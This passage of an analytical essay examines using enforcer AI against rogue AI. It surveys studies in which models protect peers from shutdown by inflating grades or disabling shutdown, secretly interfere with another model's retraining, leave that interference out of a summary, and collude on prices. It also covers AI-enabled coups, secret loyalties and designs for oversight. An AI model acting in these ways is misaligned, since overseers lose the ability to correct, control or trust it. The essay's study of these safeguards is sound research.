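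Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In one trial, 18 of 30 agents gave their work the same name. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, all the agents began betraying one another at the same time. When agents had to share a queue with limited capacity, they flooded it, and in one run 117 of 2.4 million requests got through. A single alarm could lead thousands of enforcers to overwhelm a bank or an internet provider in the same way.

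Anthropic also tested whether agents would compete when they were supposed to. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Enforcers that inspect one another might also learn to be lenient with one another, and cutting off their communication might not prevent it.

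A lone enforcer that noticed a problem would not always persuade the rest, either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and split the deciding facts among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

### Would AI shut down other AI?

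In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would carry out tasks that led to another model's shutdown. At a fictional company, one model had to grade another's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). An honest grade or a correctly finished task would get the other model shut down, and nobody told the models to prevent this.

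All eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* sometimes protected another model, for example by inflating its grades or interfering with its shutdown. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when its records described good past cooperation with that model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the task unethical. Open refusal by an enforcer is much safer than secret interference, because people then know to send a different enforcer.

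Prompts may account for some of this behaviour. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind traced earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown largely to prompts that stressed finishing the task. But Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, said the prompts in that study contained no such language.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that the behaviour exists and is stronger when past relations were good. The rates were less stable, and Gemini 3 Flash's differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI being protected with a human employee who might lose a job, and the four models in that test protected the human about as much as they had the AI. This counts against the idea that AI systems are loyal to AI as such. But an enforcer that shields a human criminal out of kindness is still failing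 at its job.

Other studies suggest that some models do favour their own kind. Cassel and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own family. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language report citing the German newspaper Bild, describes a test closer to an enforcer's job. Researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford had agents supervise another system and shut it down if necessary. The agents tried to prevent its shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases.

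A rogue AI would usually be a stranger or an enemy, and models protect those less. The greater danger is that an enforcer would protect another enforcer whose values had begun to drift, since the two might have worked together for months.

Retraining the drifted enforcer to correct it could also meet resistance. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of an experiment that would alter another model in a way they had reason to object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered and said so. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce misbehaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would interfere in ordinary work. None of the models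 had been trained as an enforcer, and developers might be able to remove the tendency to interfere.

### What evolution says about police

Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals and cells. Steven Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, modelled a group whose members compete for a common resource. If *z* is how hard one member competes and *Z* is the group's average, that member's success is

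(*z*/*Z*) × (1 − *Z*).

A member that competes harder wins a larger share of the group's total but shrinks that total. Evolution settles at a level of competition *Z* = 1 − *r*, where *r* is how closely members are related, from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. A group of full siblings (*r* = 1/2) therefore wastes half of its potential total. Policing that evens out the shares removes the reward for competing, and it can begin to spread if it takes less than 1 − *r* from those who do it.

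In Frank's model, clones have no need to police one another because their interests already agree. The same may be true of identical enforcers, which is fine as long as they are aligned. But if their values drift together, their interests will still match each other's and no longer match those of the people they work for, and nothing in the model would lead them to correct this.

Honeybee workers police one another effectively. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a worker shares more genes with the queen's sons than with a half-sister's sons. Workers eat one another's eggs, and only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. This policing has failed against at least one lineage. In South Africa in the 1990s, workers descended from a single Cape honeybee invaded other colonies and laid eggs that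 the resident workers did not destroy, killing tens of thousands of colonies.

Policing also uses resources, and members who leave it to others get the same protection without using any on it. Suppose cooperating uses 1 unit of resources and policing uses another 0.5. Honest police use 1.5 units, which puts them at a disadvantage to ordinary cooperators, who use 1. A corrupt enforcer that punishes cheats while cheating itself uses only 0.5, provided nobody punishes it.

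In the model in *Power and Corruption* (Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán, 2011), cooperation survives if enforcers have enough power to escape most punishment and use that power to cheat. The population becomes a mixture of corrupt enforcers and ordinary members who cooperate. Some wasps come close to this, because workers that destroy other workers' eggs also lay their own.

The result is partly reassuring, since enforcement can keep working after the enforcers have stopped being honest. But a low number of rogue AIs would not prove that the enforcers were aligned, because they might be suppressing every rival while making extra copies of themselves. Unlike evolution, a coalition can fund policing through taxes, so honest enforcers need not be at a disadvantage. This works only if developers keep the number of enforcers from depending on what the enforcers can acquire for themselves.

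Enforcers can do harm without being corrupt, as the immune system does when it attacks the body's own tissue. The body destroys most immune cells that would do this, but some survive, and autoimmune diseases affect roughly 5 to 10 per cent of people. In type 1 diabetes, immune cells destroy the cells that make insulin. In rheumatic fever, defences against a throat infection attack the heart, because parts of the bacterium resemble heart tissue. Similarly, a rogue AI that imitated a hospital's software could lead enforcers to attack the real software. Making the immune system more or less aggressive also carries risks. Cancer drugs that remove limits on the immune response often cause autoimmune damage, while drugs that suppress it leave patients vulnerable to infection.

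### Remedies

Each remedy for drift leaves some of the routes open.

| Remedy | Retraining | Selection | Hostile influence | Shared flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from different developers | Weakens inherited traits | Little effect | Makes one trick less likely to fool all | Strongest remedy |
| Fixed versions | Stops it | Leaves notes and settings free to change | Prevents lasting changes to weights | Leaves them in place |
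| Outside audit | Finds some traits | Can expose false scores | May find it afterwards | Finds some in advance |
| Human review of severe actions | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm |

Using models from different developers helps most when several must agree before acting. If three enforcers each make a wrong decision 5 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. Three identical copies would be wrong together 5 per cent of the time. If half of each model's mistakes came from a blind spot common to all three, the figure would be 2.7 per cent, which is still better than using identical copies. Different ways of working help too. When Anthropic searched the same software with cooperating agents and with separate ones, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. Only 12 flaws were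 found by both.

Using a variety of models increases the chance that at least one goes wrong. If each of three developers has a 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous enforcer, the chance that at least one does is about 3 per cent. The coalition would therefore gain little from variety if any enforcer could take drastic action alone.

Keeping the enforcers on a fixed version stops drift through retraining, though their notes could still drift. They would also fall behind as rogue AI changed, and rogue AI could study the same version for years. A compromise is to retrain each new version from the same old, well-tested model instead of from its predecessor. Every chain in Vo and colleagues' experiment restarted this way, and the trait faded. They cite work by Roe and colleagues in which seven other traits also faded or held steady, with rare exceptions. Whether traits would grow without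 the restarts is an open question.

Outside auditors should test enforcers under the standing instructions they use at work, because the owl experiment shows that a trait can vanish when those instructions change. They should also keep every old version of the enforcers, since Vo and colleagues could measure the hidden trait partly because they still had the original teachers for comparison. Models that recognise a test are harder to audit, and in 12 of Lynch and colleagues' 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. Outsiders can learn a great deal from internal records, as METR did in six days at OpenAI, but METR arrived after the attack.

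Human review can limit the damage from drift, though it doesn't prevent it. Suppose enforcers take 10,000 actions a day and 1 per cent are severe, such as wiping a company's server. If each review takes half an hour, seven people could review the severe actions, while reviewing all 10,000 would take more than 600 people. Fixed rules should determine which actions count as severe, because a drifting enforcer could classify its own severe actions as minor. Reviewers would also need the original records. In one of Lynch and colleagues' runs, Gemini left its interference out of its summary and disclosed it only when a simulated colleague asked exactly what had run.

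The harm from waiting for a reviewer depends on how fast the lineage spreads. During an eight-hour delay, a worm that doubled every three days would grow by about 8 per cent, while one that doubled every 53 minutes would grow more than 500-fold. Enforcers facing the faster worm could disconnect an infected machine at once, because people can undo that, and wait for approval before erasing anything.

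## Who would hold power over the enforcers?

Enforcers able to shut down rogue AI anywhere could also shut down a newspaper's servers, a rival company's AI or a government's computers. They might do this on their own or on the orders of the people who command them. Dividing control among several independent bodies is the best protection, but it slows enforcement and leaves rogue AI more places to hide.

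### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, which political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that a serious enemy makes power less worth seizing, because the generals would still have to fight that enemy after a coup. If so, governments are not necessarily most at risk of a coup when a serious enemy forces them to build a large army.

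In their model, power is worth 1 to a general who seizes it and keeps it. With the values they use for illustration, staying loyal is worth 0.25 and attempting a coup costs 0.3. The ruler's own guards have strength 1, the army has strength *x*, and the outside threat has strength *y*. The army's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength. A general gets no benefit if the outside threat wins, so loyalty is worth

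0.25 × *x*/(*x* + *y*)

and a coup is worth

*x*/(*x* + 1) × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − 0.3.

A general with an army of strength 4 rebels when facing a threat of 1, because a coup is worth 0.34 and loyalty only 0.20. If the threat is 4, the general stays loyal, because a coup is worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125.

In the model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup by adjusting the army's strength. An army of strength 4 is safe when the threat is 4, but when the threat is 1 the ruler has to keep the army down to about 2.2. Coups happen only when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler does not. If the ruler builds an army of 4 and the threat turns out to be 1, the general has a reason to rebel. If the ruler limits the army to 2.2 and the threat turns out to be 4, the army is loyal but its chance of winning is 35 per cent instead of 50.

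Coups are less common during wars and international crises, according to two studies that McMahon and Slantchev cite. This fits the model, but there are other explanations. An army at war has fewer opportunities for a coup, for example, and a crisis may rally people around their government.

Enforcer AI would usually know more about rogue AI than the people paying for it, because it would do the searching. Judging by the model, the most dangerous time would probably be after rogue AI had become rare but before officials realised it. Independent inspectors who made their own estimate of the number of rogue copies would help officials find out sooner.

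The model assumes that any general would take power if the odds were good enough. That isn't true of an aligned enforcer, so the model applies best to enforcers whose alignment has failed and to human commanders. It also assumes that the general gets nothing if the outside threat wins. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* points out that armies can also betray a ruler by standing aside, and that competent armies often survive a change of regime. If an enforcer expected a rogue AI to keep it running, a large threat would do less to keep it loyal.

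Rulers sometimes secure loyalty by sharing power. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that governments founded by rebels are unusually durable, and attribute this to deals between the leader and military commanders who had fought together for years. Sharing power with enforcer AI would work against the aim of keeping it from gaining power, and humans and the AI would have no such history to make the deal credible.

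### Guards who watch one another

If every guard needs another guard, the chain seems to have no end. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) described several ways to end it. Three guards can form a circle in which each watches the next. Voters can remove officials who fail to supervise the guards below them. And some guards are honest enough to stop corruption even when they have nothing to gain.

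Self-interest can also be enough. Hurwicz gave the example of an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials broke the chain with a sting operation, which advanced their own careers.

Having guards watch one another in a circle works only if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest. Three copies of one enforcer might all overlook the same offence or cover for one another. Similarly, voters have power over officials only if officials can't stay in office without them. People therefore need a way to stop the enforcers that doesn't depend on the enforcers' cooperation.

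Hurwicz noted that some rules can be enforced without guards, such as by spikes at a parking exit that slash the tyres of anyone who drives out the wrong way. An access key that expires after 30 days would limit enforcer AI in a similar way, provided the enforcers couldn't issue themselves new keys.

### Enforcers who take power

Enforcers that turned against people would start with advantages that rogue AI lacks. They would already have passwords, lists of unfixed security holes, permission to enter other people's machines, and probably far more computing power. People also couldn't send enforcers after them, as they usually would with a rogue AI, unless some enforcers were independent of the rest.

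### Commanders who take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could use AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys no one else. The chief executive of an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty, which they would then build into their successors. Or a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself.

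Enforcer AI could help with a coup even if it controlled no weapons. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by very small forces, including 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. Such a force can win if the rest of the army stays out, and people are less likely to resist a coup that seems certain to succeed. Enforcers with access to military networks could block loyal officers' communications or send them false reports that the coup had wide support.

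Preparations for this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary enforcement, because anyone who finds a security hole can either fix it or exploit it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several parties to monitor even defensive hacking, so that nobody can find a hole and secretly keep it open.

A coup by people could also turn into a coup by AI. A LessWrong commenter discussing *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it. Misaligned systems would then have a good opportunity to keep the power for themselves.

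### A mandate that widens

Even without a coup, the enforcers' targets could also expand from rogue replicators to rivals and critics. Whether an AI is rogue depends on who is entitled to direct it, and governments can change that. If a government required a licence to run a powerful model and then refused one to an opposition party, the party's AI would count as rogue. A large AI company advising on the rules might want them to cover its competitors' open-weight models.

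Other powers justified by serious threats have been used for minor matters. British ministers presented a 2000 surveillance law as a tool against terrorism and serious crime, but it also gave powers to local councils. In 2008 the council in Poole used it to watch a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful.

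AI makes such uses easier. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and that AI could let them enforce the law selectively against opponents. Mistakes would also help hide deliberate abuse. If enforcers wrongly shut down 10,000 legitimate agents, as in the earlier example of a detector with a low error rate, 50 deliberate shutdowns of critics' agents would add only half a per cent to the total. An auditor would have to check whose agents were shut down as well as how many.

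Technical limits on what officials can see would help if they lasted. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann favour automatic monitors that reveal nothing to people unless the data meets criteria agreed in advance. They cite ThinThread, a system developed at the US National Security Agency that kept information about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system without those protections.

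### When every guard is a copy

Human enforcers can refuse orders, and when a plot needs many people, any of them might expose it. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy refused President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry contributed to Nixon's resignation the following year.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 23,000. If the force is instead 1,000 copies of one model that all decide the same way, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 99 per cent. Real soldiers often follow one another's lead, so the actual difference is smaller, but still large.

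A force made up of copies of one model could also fail by refusing orders it should follow. If the model wrongly judged a lawful emergency order to be illegal, every copy would refuse at once, whereas a human force would lose only a few members.

Plotters could also test their requests on a copy of the enforcers' model. A general who asks soldiers about a coup risks exposure every time, but someone with private access to the model could try thousands of wordings and erase the records. If 1 wording in 1,000 works, a plotter who tries 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of finding one, and could then send it to every enforcer. Davidson and colleagues warn of a similar search for arguments that would persuade military AI. Logging all use of the model, including by senior executives and officials, would make this much riskier for plotters.

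Developers can train enforcers to refuse illegal orders, but an enforcer that judges its commanders' orders may also reject legitimate correction. Developers could limit this conflict by allowing enforcers to refuse to act but not to resist being switched off. This doesn't settle who interprets the law in unclear cases. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI trained to defer completely to a committee would allow the committee to stage a coup.

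### Would winning mean giving AI more power?

A rogue AI much more capable than people might beat any defender that had to wait for human instructions. People who limited their AI to simple, predictable orders could lose to an opponent that planned its whole campaign itself. Switching off all advanced AI might be even worse, because a copy of the rogue AI could survive while its strongest opponents were offline. On this argument, people would have to hand the entire defence to AI. They might then have to keep building more powerful enforcers indefinitely, because nobody could prove that the last rogue copy was gone.

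If aligned AI can match rogue AI with equal resources, as the strategy-stealing assumption holds, a coalition with 99 per cent of the resources could exercise some restraint. It could use slower systems that people understand better, because a rogue AI that grew only slightly faster would need decades to catch up. Restraint may also make rebellion less likely, since in McMahon and Slantchev's model a force is most likely to rebel when it is larger than the threat requires.

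This reply is more convincing about how powerful the AI must be than about how much people must delegate to it, since the assumption already depends on people letting their own AI do the planning. The reply also fails if a rogue AI could win with a single strike.

Enforcers can act quickly without broad powers. Officials could let them disconnect infected machines without asking permission, but forbid them to enter government networks or obtain more chips. That would probably be enough against a worm that infects television boxes. The argument for giving enforcers full power is much stronger against a superintelligent AI, but doing so would also be much more dangerous, because people would then be least able to take the power back.

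### Four ways to organise enforcement

| Design | Who could most easily abuse it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One global force | Its commanders, or the enforcers themselves | Little speed or coverage, but one flaw could disable all of it |
| Rival national forces | Each government, against its citizens and other countries | Coverage in countries that refuse to cooperate, and time at borders |
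| Competing private defenders | The companies and their largest clients | Coverage of devices whose owners don't pay |
| Many mutually checking systems | A majority acting together | Speed, because major actions need agreement |

A single global force could follow a lineage of rogue AI across borders without negotiating, but nobody else would have the expertise to check it. Davidson and colleagues make this objection to a single national AI project. They argue that its auditors would be far behind it technically unless they relied on the project's own AI, which might share any secret loyalties the project had. They accept that centralising development could improve security and reduce racing between developers, but they recommend avoiding it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

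Rival national forces could resist one another, so capturing one would not give anyone control of the world. But they would do little to protect citizens from their own government. They could also start conflicts, because software that can enter foreign computers to remove rogue AI can also attack those computers. Peterson and colleagues describe this problem for defensive nanotechnology, where each country may strike first because it fears that another will, even if none wants a war. They propose that all countries deploy the system at the same time, but say they see no simple answer to the danger that one country will be ready early.

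A country could instead divide enforcement between separate domestic agencies. Some governments already keep armed groups outside the regular army, and *Risk Mitigation, Regime Security, and Militias* (Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell, 2016) argues that such groups offset the risk of a coup. But dividing forces often makes coordination worse. If two enforcement agencies don't share information, it is harder to seize control of both, but each may miss what the other has found.

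If private companies provided the defense, a client who distrusted one could hire another. But these companies would sell more protection if people overestimated the threat, and they would know more about the threat than their clients do. A defender owned by an AI company might also be quick to classify a competitor's agents as rogue. Few owners of the poorly maintained devices where rogue AI is most likely to survive would pay for protection, so governments would have to fund it.

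Peterson and colleagues prefer a network of systems that watch one another and act at once against any that malfunctions. The network's design would be public. They compare it to the US Constitution, which divides power to prevent tyranny even though this makes government slower.

The size of this drawback depends on how many bodies must agree. Suppose five independent bodies control the enforcers' most severe actions, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a separate 10 per cent chance of being unavailable in an emergency.

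| Approvals needed | Chance that corrupt bodies can act alone | Chance that absences block a lawful action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 per cent | 41 per cent |

Requiring approval from three of the five bodies is a reasonable compromise only if the bodies are independent. If all five relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled the adviser might control every vote. Collecting approvals would also take time, and the delay would matter most against a fast-spreading lineage.

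Mutual checks also need computers that are very hard to hack, since an attacker who could break into one watcher could probably break into many similar ones. Peterson and colleagues say that suitable methods have existed for decades, but that companies rarely adopt secure software if it costs even 3 per cent more.

A majority can also change the rules. In 2016 a hacker took about $60 million in cryptocurrency from a fund on Ethereum, a network whose supporters said its code was law. Most of the network then adopted new software that returned the money, but Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent.

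### Which safeguards help against which danger

| Safeguard | Enforcers take power | Commanders take power | Mandate widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules of action | Little help if the enforcers ignore them | Helps if enforcers refuse orders that break them | Makes changes visible |
| Split authority | Helps if enforcers can't act without approval | Strongest protection | Fails if all the bodies want to widen it |
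| Logs | Help to detect preparations | Expose slow plots, but too late for sudden ones | Show who the targets were |
| Expiry dates | Help if enforcers can't renew their own access | Limit emergency powers | Force a regular decision |

The public could see the rules on which systems enforcers may target, what they may do to those systems and how an owner can appeal, while the methods for detecting rogue AI stayed secret. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for military AI, in which the public would see redacted documents and several trusted groups, including legislators from all major parties, would see the full ones.

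Logs are useful only if the enforcers and their commanders can't alter them, so an outside body should keep its own copy. Somebody also has to read the logs in time to act on them. Davidson and colleagues expect later review to help mainly when a plotter needs many improper answers from an AI, and less with military systems, where a single order could be enough for a catastrophe.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire after four years, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Congress also voted to renew one of the remaining temporary powers before the public knew that the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the practice in 2013, and when the power's next expiry date forced a vote in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.
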